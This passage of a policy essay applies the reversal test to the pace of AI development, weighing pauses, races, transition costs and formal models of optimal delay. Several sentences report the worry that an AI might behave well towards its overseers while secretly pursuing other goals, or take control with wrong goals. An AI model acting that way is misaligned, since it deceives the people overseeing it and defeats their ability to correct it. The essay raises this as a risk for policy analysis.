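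These examples weaken the claim that slowing a valuable technology always requires a world government, but they don't show that slowing one is wise. In another of Grace's examples, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year around the world. Someone who accepts that restraint is possible may still object to the slow pace in a case like this.

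### The positions people took in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, more than 1,200 people signed it, and they did not call for a stop or a pause. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them, because society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece 2026). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request and stressed that it was not a call to change the pace now.

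This letter is about the ability to slow AI if that becomes necessary, so a signature on it does not show which pace the signatory prefers. The signatories want more of this ability and presumably would not want less, so they pass the reversal test on it. Some may think today's pace is about right and still want to be able to slow down, just as a driver who is happy with the car's speed still wants brakes.

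The letter's opponents don't have to favour acceleration either. They may expect governments to use the brakes too early or for the wrong purposes, which is an objection to the means. But an opponent who says the brakes would be harmful because any slower pace would be harmful has made a claim about speed, and we can ask that person whether the American government should try to speed AI up.

AI companies are in a more complicated position because each controls only its own pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that they increasingly agree the pace may soon make a slowdown necessary, though none can risk slowing down alone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI.

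The prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline is a situation in which each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both held back. Suppose a company most wants its rivals to slow down while it races ahead. Its second choice is for everyone to slow down, its third is for everyone to race, and its last is to slow down alone. The company then prefers a faster pace for itself and a slower one for the industry as a whole. Both preferences pass the reversal test, and they don't contradict each other. A company head who calls for a general slowdown while hiring as many researchers as possible may be insincere, but the reversal test can't show it.

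Amodei's proposal to pace frontier AI passes the test more directly. Someone who believes that AI has advanced faster than politics can keep up with can answer that a slower pace would be better, or better under certain conditions, without defending today's pace. If they wanted to keep that pace and speed up politics instead, they would have to explain why a somewhat slower pace would not also help. The harm from delaying medicines might be a good answer, but they would then have to compare it with the harm from politics falling further behind.

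People who openly favour acceleration also pass the reversal test. They commonly argue that faster AI would bring better medicine and greater prosperity to billions of people alive now, while its effects in the far future are too uncertain to count for much. Someone who argues this way might accept a one-year delay that cut the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points, but refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. They would be weighing the benefits of speed against its risks, and could change their mind if the estimates changed.

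It is less clear how much faster accelerationists want AI to go. Some who use the label may only mean that nobody should slow AI down, and then they owe the same explanation as anyone else who rejects both slowing down and speeding up. Those who do want a faster pace should be able to say roughly when they would stop adding speed. This is hard to avoid for those who make the popular argument that AI will become safer as aeroplanes, cars and anaesthesia did, through people using them widely, finding out what went wrong and fixing it. Learning from use takes time, so if new systems arrive faster than people can learn from the old ones, the argument begins to favour a slower pace.

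The reversal test applies to opponents of acceleration as well as to opponents of slowdowns. Someone might oppose a government programme to speed up AI because it would put people out of work before they could retrain. If a slightly faster pace would do that, a slightly slower one should give workers more time. Someone who also opposes a slightly slower pace has to name something that would be lost by slowing down. They also have to explain why that loss would outweigh the benefit to workers, when a similar gain from speeding up would not outweigh the harm to workers.

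Supporters of a complete halt pass the reversal test most easily. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities. The Center for AI Safety reported that the letter had over 50,000 signatories. The signatories reject a faster route to superintelligence and want a slower one, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of status quo bias. This is not evidence that they are right, since someone who wanted superintelligence by next month would also pass. Many signatories may also hold views about ordinary AI, such as systems for reading medical scans, which the moratorium would not cover. If they think this kind of AI should develop neither faster nor slower than it does now, they need to explain why the current pace is best, as would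 anyone else with that view.

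## Reasons for keeping the current pace that could pass the test

Someone who thinks AI should go neither slower nor faster can answer the reversal test by arguing that today's pace is a local optimum, meaning that a slightly slower or faster pace would be worse. They could also argue that another pace would be better, but that the losses from switching to it would outweigh the gains or that the switch would go wrong. Someone who gives this second answer doesn't have to claim that today's pace is better than those near it.

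### Whether competition selects the right pace

Bostrom and Ord accept that natural selection has probably brought the heart close to its best size. A similar argument for the current pace of AI development would rest on competition. A company that improves its models too slowly loses customers, and one that spends too much on speed runs out of money. After some years, the surviving companies should be those that chose roughly the right speed.

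Bostrom and Ord think the argument from evolution works for a human trait only under four conditions. The trait must play the same role now as it did in the Pleistocene. A taste for sugar helped people when food was scarce, but it harms them when chocolate bars are always within reach. The trade-offs must also be unchanged, and evolution must have had time to reach the best value. Finally, what helped people leave descendants must also make human lives go well, and a capacity for plunder and cruelty does not.

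The pace of AI meets these conditions poorly. Circumstances and trade-offs change whenever the models become much more capable, and only a few companies have competed to build the most advanced ones, and only for a few years. Selection also needs competing variants, such as animals with hearts of different sizes, but the world has only one overall pace of AI at a time.

The match between what competition rewards and what is good for people is weaker still, because much of what AI does affects outsiders, who neither build it nor buy it. Let F(p) be the value of pace p to the companies and their customers, and E(p) its value to outsiders, so overall value is V(p) = F(p) + E(p). Suppose competition works well enough to bring the pace to the peak of F, where the slope of F is zero. The slope of V at that pace then equals the slope of E. If slightly faster AI would help outsiders on balance, for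 instance through medical discoveries that anyone can use, the world would gain from going faster. If it would harm them on balance, for instance through accidents or lost jobs, the world would gain from going slower. The companies' pace can be best overall only if a small change would bring outsiders gains and losses that cancel out, a coincidence that would need its own explanation.

Competition may not even produce the pace the competitors want. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe how the choice looks to people who favour a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans in every cognitive field. If neither of two countries races, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race and get 2 points instead of 3.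 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture because they think racing is too dangerous to benefit even the likely winner. If they are right, a country that races is making a mistake, and there is even less reason to trust the resulting pace.

A similar problem may arise among AI systems. According to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), systems that value anything above their own fitness are likely to lose out to systems that don't. That forecast may be wrong, but competition among companies can also produce winners that aren't good for people.

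Supporters of accelerationism often trust markets to set the pace of AI development. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises them for a "blind faith in markets to guide technological development" and describes this as more worrying than their faith in technology. But trust in markets can't justify today's pace, because governments already affect it through export controls and other policies. Someone who trusts markets should want the pace that companies would choose without those policies, which may be faster or slower.

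One might instead trust an arrangement because people have long lived with it, even if nobody can say exactly why it works. *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* objects that Bostrom and Ord's reasoning implies the present state of nature is incidental and has no wisdom in it. That objection has some force for human intelligence, which has a long history, but today's pace of AI development has hardly any. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, development there is about twice as fast as it was a few years ago, so people who trust long experience have more of it with slower development than with the present pace.

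### Transition costs

Bostrom and Ord point out that transition costs can justify keeping the status quo even where it is not a local optimum. Their example is the United States, which might be right to keep its customary units because switching would be so expensive, even though few people doubt that the metric system is better.

A slowdown in AI could leave half-built data centres without a use, break up research teams and put people out of work. An acceleration could raise the price of chips and electricity and draw researchers away from other fields. These transition costs justify keeping the present pace only if they are larger than the gain from moving to a better one. Suppose a change of pace does 3 units of harm once and then brings 1 unit of benefit a year. The total benefit exceeds the harm if the new pace lasts for more than three years.

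Bostrom and Ord think people easily exaggerate the transition costs of human enhancement, because the costs would come once and the benefits would be permanent. But transition costs are a better objection to a short AI pause than to a lasting slowdown. In the example, a six-month pause would bring only half a unit of benefit, and companies would have to wind down their projects and then restart them. A moderate slowdown that lasted ten years would bring 10 units of benefit for a transition cost of 3.

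Some costs of changing the pace, such as writing a law and training inspectors, are about the same for a small change as for a large one. A 1% change would hardly justify them, so a person can reasonably reject a 1% change in either direction. The same costs are a weaker reason to reject a 30% change, because the possible gain is much larger. Transition costs can therefore justify keeping the current pace if it is close to the best one, but may not if it is far from it.

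Transition costs include only what people would lose from now on, so they exclude the money that companies have already spent on data centres. Nebel notes that many philosophers and economists deny that past investment is a reason to continue with a project. If a pause covered only the training of more advanced models, companies could use many of the same chips to run their existing models, and the loss would be much smaller than the price of the data centres.

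Nebel also imagines a genie who offers the British Parliament a free switch to driving on the right, with the signs reversed and every driver used to the new side. A similar offer can test whether transition costs are someone's real reason for keeping the current pace of AI. The genie would speed AI up or slow it down by 10% and adjust every contract, career and investment plan to match. Anyone who would still refuse both changes must have another reason.

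The defence is also weaker for AI than for measurement units, because keeping AI's current pace keeps changing daily life in a way that keeping American units does not. Workers have to learn new skills and governments have to revise their laws as the systems improve. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) predicted that older workers would struggle to keep up by retraining, and that badly managed disruption might bring irrational and destructive movements to power. Burdens like these come from the pace itself and recur every year, so they are a reason to go slower.

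### Attempts that backfire

Bostrom and Ord's test is about the consequences of changing a quantity, but one can also consider the consequences of trying to change it. Suppose a person thinks that an attempt to slow AI and an attempt to speed it up would each have bad consequences overall. A good explanation would be that both attempts would fail and leave matters worse than before.

The reasoning behind the test applies much less well to attempts to change the pace than to the changes themselves. A slightly slower pace and a slightly faster one are unlikely to both be worse than today's, because few paces are local optima. It is much more likely that an attempt to slow AI and an attempt to speed it up would both do harm. If a car is stuck in mud, pushing it forwards or backwards may make it sink deeper, wherever the car is. So rejecting both attempts is not suspicious in the way that rejecting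 both changes is. The question about attempts is also closer to the one governments face, since they can adopt a policy but can't simply choose a pace.

Whether the risk of failure is a good reason not to attempt a slowdown depends on how much could be gained or lost. Let G be the gain from a successful slowdown, L the loss from a failed attempt, and p the probability of success. The attempt is worth making if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or equivalently if p is greater than L/(G + L). For example, p must be above 50% if the gain and loss would be equal, but only above 20% if the gain would be four times the loss.

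To defend the current pace, someone who thinks a slower one would be better needs to show only that attempts to slow AI would backfire. They can reject speeding AI up because it would be bad even if it worked. Someone who doesn't know which direction is better needs evidence about both attempts to slow AI and attempts to speed it up.

Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023) summarises a debate about how a pause might go wrong. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, and many had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a simple six-month pause, but none would defend that proposal.

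Less careful developers could catch up while the careful ones obey a pause. Nora Belrose, who thought a pause would probably backfire, expected the least cautious researchers to work for laboratories based in countries that hadn't joined it. She also expected illegal laboratories to rent computing power abroad.

Supporters of a pause replied that the leading developers could stop for slightly less time than their lead. If Western companies were two years ahead of China, they could spend almost two years on safety and still build the dangerous systems first. The best time to stop would be just before such systems arrived. The plan's weakness is that perhaps nobody will know how long the lead is or when the danger will begin. David Manheim, who wanted governments to pause AI until they had set up a regulator, thought more countries could join. He cited treaties limiting nuclear weapons and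 the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. He believed most treaties do some good even when they fall short of their aims.

A pause could also create a compute overhang. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so companies could suddenly train much larger models when it ended. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, the same budget would buy about 19% more after a six-month pause and four times as much after a four-year pause. The jump would normally take AI no further than it would have got without the pause, but developers could skip the intermediate models, in which they might have found and corrected faults while the systems were still fairly simple.

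Governments could avoid much of the jump by lifting the pause in stages. Belrose doubted that they would manage this, because political pressure to end the pause would grow as other countries caught up. The size of the jump also depends on how many chips companies buy during the pause. If companies expect a long pause, they may buy fewer chips, and manufacturers may build fewer factories.

Matthew Barnett raised the opposite worry, that a temporary ban might become permanent. His example was the moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, which later became a lasting ban. Other moratoriums have ended as planned, such as the one on recombinant DNA research that began in 1974. Manheim doubted that a pause on AI would stay in place once people agreed that it no longer served a purpose. Alexander expects any pause to be temporary because he thinks better chips and training methods will eventually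 let people train advanced AI on a laptop, and few governments would be willing to ban laptops.

Barnett thinks an indefinite pause would either collapse, releasing the stored-up computing power, or need increasingly harsh international pressure to sustain it. A pause can't both end in a sudden jump and last forever, so an opponent estimating the expected harm has to weight the harm of each outcome by its probability. Counting both harms in full would make a pause look worse than it is.

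Attempts to speed AI up could backfire too. If a country accelerates to beat its rivals, they may accelerate in response, so that nobody gains a lead and everyone has less time for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing increases several risks of catastrophe, by which they mean at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. For example, AI systems with the wrong goals might take control, or a country might start a war to stop a rival from reaching AGI first. Speeding AI up could also end up slowing it down, if a serious accident turned the public against AI. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, and Germany went on to close all its reactors.

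Supporters of racing reply that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their users and designers intend, needs advanced models to study and may soon need them to do the research, so faster AI development would also speed up progress on safety. They also expect their rivals to race whatever anyone else does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that cooperation and deterrence can change what opponents do.

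Many of these harms could happen without any change of policy. Countries and companies already compete, and a serious accident is possible at today's pace. A harm counts as backfiring only to the extent that trying to change the pace makes it more likely. Most of Belrose's predictions are about a ban that some countries adopt and others don't, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if funders gradually moved their money to safer projects. Someone who defends the current pace on these grounds has to show that every practical way of improving it would probably backfire, which is much harder than showing that a badly enforced ban would.

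### The value of what already exists

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias in favour of existing things. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, argues for keeping what is valuable even when something of greater value could replace it. He thinks that people who would always make the exchange care only about the amount of value and not about the valuable things themselves. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, illustrate the idea with Michelangelo's *David*. If Michelangelo had made it from a unique material and could destroy it to make an even more beautiful statue of Eve, on Cohen's view he should leave *David* alone. Things can also have personal value from someone's relation to them, as a wedding dress has for the woman who wore it.

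Nebel argues that Cohen's principle can make status quo bias rational. If the principle is correct, people have a reason to keep a valuable thing because it already exists. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence could say that either change would damage existing ways of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue because other reasons may outweigh the reason to keep what exists. Cohen agreed that a large enough gain could justify replacing a valuable thing, though people should still regret the loss. He also held that justice always takes priority over conservation.

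Cohen believed his view fell outside the reversal test, which covers only claims about overall consequences. Nebel disagrees. He thinks an outcome can be better partly because people in it have done what they had reason to do, such as preserving valuable things. If Nebel is right, a conservative who rejects both a slower and a faster pace still has to say what each change would damage.

For AI, it is hard to see how the answer could be the pace itself. If a clifftop village loses a metre of land to the sea every year, people who love the village want the erosion to slow down or stop. They have no reason to keep it at exactly one metre a year. Similarly, someone who values a profession or a school's way of teaching may regret what AI does to it, but they don't value the speed at which AI changes it. Nebel accepts that the status quo sometimes destroys valuable things and that Cohen's principle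 does not support keeping it in those cases.

Where AI threatens valuable things, the principle favours going slower. How things change also matters. Cohen wanted All Souls, his Oxford college, to keep its identity, though not to stay exactly the same. Pugh and colleagues point out that the college has installed plumbing and electricity without losing its character, whereas a modern glass tower in the middle of its main quad would be an intrusion. A slower pace would give institutions more time to fit AI into what they already do.

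But going slower does not always preserve more. Pugh and colleagues argue that life-extending drugs would conserve something valuable, since ageing destroys abilities that people already have. If faster AI progress brought such drugs sooner, it would save some people alive now whom slower progress would not. Applying Cohen's principle therefore means comparing what AI threatens with what it could save. The comparison may favour a slower or a faster pace, but the principle does not favour the present pace just because it is the present one.

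A defender of the present pace could reply that AI research is a valuable practice, and Nebel includes practices and traditions among the things worth preserving. A complete halt might destroy the research community and its customs. A 10% change in either direction would leave them much as they are, so this is a reason to oppose a halt but not a modest adjustment. It may not be a very strong reason either, because today's pace of AI is new. Pugh and colleagues think that a shared history gives people more reason to keep something than its mere existence does. If Michelangelo had just finished a statue of Eve and wanted to replace it with a better one, they would find that much easier to accept than the loss of David.

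*Warrants to conserve* (2021) tries to explain reasons for conservation without excusing status quo bias. It proposes that certain features of a thing, or the value that depends on them, directly justify conserving it. On this account, a defender of today's pace would have to name the features that make it worth conserving. The obvious candidates are its good effects, but a defender who relies on those still has to compare them with the effects of other paces.

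### When people disagree about the risk

A person may also think that another pace would probably be slightly better but might be far worse. Bostrom and Ord accept this as a reason for keeping the status quo if the expected losses are larger than the expected gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because the results could also be better than anyone expected. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus debating whether to raise their intelligence to the level of modern humans. The tribe would have underestimated the benefits because they could not have foreseen literature or music.

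A small difference in the estimated chance of harm can decide whether someone should support a faster pace. Suppose a faster pace has a 90% chance of bringing 5 units of benefit and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm. The expected result is a loss of half a unit. If the chances are 95% and 5% instead, the expected result is a gain of 2.25 units. Two people who disagree only about whether the chance of harm is 10% or 5% should therefore reach opposite conclusions, and neither may have much evidence for their figure.

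The reversal test can do little when a disagreement about risk rests on competing intuitions like these. The opponent of a change has already given a reason for opposing it, that it is too dangerous. The supporter disagrees, and the test can't settle which of them is right. This gives some support to Clarke's view that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord supposed.

Some disagreements about AI are of this kind. In the debate that *Pause For Thought* describes, Belrose saw the good behaviour of language models, such as their refusal to say racist things, as a sign that alignment was going well. Others replied that a model might behave well towards people who had power over it while secretly having different goals. Both views fit the same observations. Testing today's models more thoroughly may not settle this, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, it is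 often hard to tell whether findings about weaker systems apply to more powerful ones. Alexander put the chance that AI will destroy the world at about 20%. He also gave more than a 50% chance that, without AI, humanity would be dead or in steep decline within a century. No experiment produced these figures, and someone with different intuitions could reasonably give very different ones.

Other claims about risk are easier to check. Manheim concluded from the debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, and he expected evidence to narrow it. Researchers can test how often safety methods that work on small models also work on large ones, which bears on whether a slowdown would hold back alignment research. Historians can count how many temporary moratoriums became permanent. Governments can track whether restricted chips reach countries outside an agreement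 and how far ahead the leading developers are. The case that a pause would backfire depends largely on questions like these, while judgments about whether people could control AI far more capable than themselves rely much more on intuition.

The test also has some use when people have only their intuitions. Suppose someone fears that faster AI would escape human control and that slower AI would leave humanity poor and exposed to other disasters. If they reject even a slight change in either direction, they must think that today's pace balances these two dangers almost exactly, so that any small change would increase one danger more than it reduced the other. Vague intuitions can't support such a precise claim.

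## Models of how fast AI should be developed

Someone who rejects both a slower and a faster pace could answer the reversal test with a calculation. If today's pace came out as the best one in a model of AI's benefits and dangers, without having been put into the model beforehand, that would be a reason to keep it apart from its being the status quo. Most existing models are used to work out when a powerful AI system should arrive, and a slower pace means a later date. A system that is ten years away at today's pace would take eleven years if the pace were 9% lower.

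### A small model of delay

Suppose an AI system will bring great benefits unless it causes a catastrophe that destroys everything of value. Let p(T) be the chance of catastrophe if people delay the system by T years, and let c be the share of the benefits that each year of delay costs. The expected value of the system, as a fraction of what a safe system would be worth now, is

V(T) = (1 − p(T)) × e^(−cT)

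Delay raises the first factor if people use the time to make the system safer, and it always lowers the second. A little more delay is worthwhile when the risk is falling by more than c(1 − p) a year. The factor 1 − p appears because delay loses nothing in the cases where the system would have caused a catastrophe anyway.

With p at 10% and c at 0.7%, the threshold is 0.7% × 0.9, or about 0.63 percentage points a year. If a year's delay lowers the risk by 1 point, to 9%, the expected value rises from 0.900 to about 0.904, so the delay is worthwhile. If it lowers the risk by only 0.5 points, the expected value falls to about 0.899. It would then be better for AI to arrive a year earlier, as long as that also raised the risk by only 0.5 points.

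The level of the risk matters much less than how fast it falls. The threshold would be 0.35 percentage points a year if p were 50%, and 0.69 if p were 1%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can therefore agree about delay with someone who puts it at 50%, and two people who both put it at 10% can disagree if they expect it to fall at different rates.

The current level of risk matters if safety work removes a fixed proportion of it. If each year's work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, it lowers a 50% risk by 5 percentage points in a year, but a 1% risk by only 0.1 points. Further delay is then worthwhile until the risk falls to about 6%.

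In the small model, today's pace is the best one only if the risk is falling faster than the threshold just before the date the system would arrive at that pace, and more slowly just after it. That would be a coincidence unless something connected the fall in risk to the arrival date. For example, if a safety programme needed five years and the system was due in five years, arriving earlier could cut the programme short and arriving later would gain little.

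### What a year of delay costs

The figure of 0.7% is close to the share of living people who die each year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of the world's population. If advanced AI would have saved nearly all of them, a year's delay means that roughly that share of the people who could have benefited die before it arrives.

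People who also count future generations should use a much smaller c. If humanity could flourish for a million years, a year's delay loses about a millionth of that future, and almost any improvement in safety would justify the delay. But delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to other existential risks (extinction or permanent ruin). If those risks totaled 0.1% a year, c would be at least 0.1% and the threshold about 0.09 points.

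*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares the same two dangers. Superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it tends to lower total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the others. This rule depends on levels of risk, whereas the small model's rule depends on how fast AI risk falls. The two rules are compatible if safety work removes a fixed proportion of AI risk each year, because a high risk then falls by more percentage points a year than a low one.

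*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs similar dangers and finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. People who care only about their own survival should accept more risk. A company or government may therefore go too fast for everyone else even if it correctly judges what is best for its own members.

*The AI dilemma* (2024), by the economist Charles Jones, considers economic growth instead of lives saved. In Bostrom's summary, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

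An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. The planner maximises the chance of survival multiplied by the value of life at the end. Let y be income as a multiple of today's. If the value of life is 5 + ln(y), which rises without limit as income grows, the planner should run the AI for 50 years and accept a total risk of 39%. If it is 6 − 1/y, which can never exceed 6, the planner should stop after about 6 years, with a total risk of 6%. Both formulas give the same value for life today and for a small raise in today's income.

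If AI also lowers death rates, the planner in Jones's model can accept a much larger total risk, because longer life does not lose value the way extra income does.

### The interests of people now alive

Bostrom, who helped devise the reversal test, asks when it would be best for people alive today to launch superintelligence, leaving future generations for separate work. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would lower their risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone instead, launching it immediately gives a higher life expectancy than never launching it if (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

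These limits come from comparing launching now with never launching, and a delay may be better than either. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tabulates the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. A selection of these results follows.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
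| None | None | None |
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The optimal delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If the work achieves little, waiting mostly means that more people die before the launch, and if it is very quick, a short wait is enough.

The best delay also depends on what people value. With a starting risk of 20% and a tenth of it removed each year, the best delay is 8.1 months. It grows to 2.6 years if people discount future years of life by 3% a year. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best. If each extra year of life matters a little less than the one before, the best delay is 1.1 years.

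Bostrom's assumption about the death rate makes a bigger difference. To give people an average of 40 more years to live, he has them die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year. The actual rate, at 170,000 deaths a day, is only about 0.75% a year, because most people now alive are not yet old. About a third as many people would therefore die during a short delay as his model implies. With c at 0.75% in the small model, the best delay in the same case is about ten years instead of eight months. Allowing for the rise in the death rate as people now alive age would make the best delay somewhat shorter than ten years.

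Bostrom separates the time until AGI exists from any pause between building it and putting it into wide use. He expects safety work to go fastest in the first weeks or months after AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system, and to stay fast for perhaps another year. In many of his scenarios, the best course is therefore to reach AGI sooner than people otherwise would and then pause for months or a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers could learn most of what they need from today's models, there would be less reason to hurry to AGI.

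He also considers safety tests. With them, the best policy is a rule for when to launch instead of a fixed date. People launch quickly if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests he imagines can identify a terrible system but can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

The best launch date differs from person to person. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, so Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier date.

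The statistician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the paper's calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and that people would still quote it in support of acceleration. A reply said that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more complex moral view, and that it is useful to work out what they imply. That is a fair defence, but it also means that the calculation alone cannot determine the best pace. Bostrom says that his results do not imply particular policies, partly because attempts to pause may backfire.

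### Learning by developing and by waiting

The models so far mostly assume the risk is known. *Technology Speed Limits* models a technology when nobody yet knows whether it is good or bad. Using it on a larger scale increases the gains if it is good and the losses if it is bad, and nobody can scale it back down. People learn about it by developing it, because a larger scale reveals more of its effects, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. Developing it risks locking in a harmful technology, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

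In this model, a firm controls the technology and knows at least as much about it as the regulator, but the firm gives too little weight to society's losses or gains too much from success. The proposed regulator works out how far it would scale up at each date if it controlled the technology itself, and makes that the firm's limit. The firm can choose any scale up to the limit. As new information arrives, the regulator decides how far to raise the limit.

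The regulator can safely leave the firm free below the limit because the firm is keener to scale up than society is. If even the firm holds back, it has information that makes holding back at least as good for society. The main result is that no other policy guarantees society a better worst-case outcome, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favours scaling up. Among the policies with this guarantee, the limit is also the only one that the regulator would never have reason to replace later.

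This supports a kind of rule, but not a particular level of strictness. If the regulator's evidence favours rapid development, the limit could be well above today's pace. *Technology Speed Limits* leaves the level of the limit to democratic deliberation. It says the 2023 call for a pause looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

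Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, shows how much the optimal rate depends on where learning about harms comes from. In the first period of his two-period model, a planner decides how widely people should use AI, and if AI is harmful, wider use makes the harm more likely to become apparent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that using AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 in each. The expected result of the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4, a loss of 0.2, so a planner who could not learn would refuse. But a planner who can learn finds out from full use in the first period whether AI is harmful, and stops if it is. Otherwise, people gain another 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.9 now. The expected total is −0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9, a gain of 0.43, so the planner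 should go ahead. If nobody could undo the decision, the second period would bring a further expected loss of 0.18, and full use would be a mistake.

Gans contrasts this with a model by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman in which people learn simply as time passes. He calls this lab learning. The table shows how learning changes the best level of AI use in the first period, compared with the best level for a planner who cannot learn. An optimist here is a planner who would use AI even without learning more.

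| How people learn | If they can reverse AI use | If they cannot reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | More use | Less for an optimist, more for some pessimists |
| In the lab | No change | Less for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

A pause is therefore most useful when people can learn during it and could not undo a mistake. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* reaches the same conclusion from Gans's work. According to the paper, if people cannot learn about the harms during a pause, there is no alternative to going ahead unless they are very worried.

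Gans writes about the use of AI and harms such as misinformation and lost jobs. An argument for wider use does not necessarily support faster development, because companies could stop training more capable models while everyone else learned from using the existing ones. His argument is also weaker for catastrophes, because people can observe that AI has disrupted schools and then respond, but nobody could learn from human extinction.

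### How the value of a pause changes with its length

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a pause agreed between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. At full speed, the leader's AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. During the pause, both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research.

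| Length of the pause | Chance of catastrophe | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No pause, both race | 80% | |
| 12 months | 27% | 53 points |
| 24 months | 6.7% | 20 points |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 4.4 points |
| 48 months | 1.5% | 0.8 points |

The first year of the pause helps far more than the fourth. Under the small model's threshold with c at 0.7%, a year of pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.7 points, which the fourth year barely does. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the third year is worthwhile but the fourth is not.

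These figures assume that the first country to finish somehow also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the second country finishes developing its AI too, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79% rather than 6.7%. What happens after the pause can therefore matter more than extending it by a year.

A longer pause is also harder to sustain. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that secretly restarts can advance faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months after two years.

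In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 points if both comply, and a country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time and 1 if it does. Cheating no longer gives a higher expected score once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%. As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high, and after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring would let the agreement last 31.8 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

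Gan also finds that slowing down at the wrong time can be dangerous. If only the leader adopts a monthly ceiling on risk, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%. The ceiling slows the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to build equally dangerous ones.

### Which assumptions have evidence behind them

None of these models gives today's pace as the best one. The list below includes some of the assumptions that determine whether a model favours faster or slower development.

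| Model | Favours more speed | Favours less speed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Delay costs many lives | Risk falls quickly with time |
| Jones | Extra income keeps its value; AI lengthens lives | Extra income soon matters little |
| Bostrom | Life after superintelligence is much better | People discount future years |
| *Technology Speed Limits* | Development reveals the dangers | Waiting reveals them; scaling up is irreversible |
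| Gans | People learn through use and can undo it | People learn in the lab and cannot undo use |
| Gan | The follower keeps racing | Both countries comply and inspectors detect cheating |

Death rates are the best-measured input to these models. Bostrom also draws on health economics research for his figure for how quickly extra years of life lose value. Researchers can measure the growth of computing power too, but Gan assumes it doubles every six months instead of estimating the rate.

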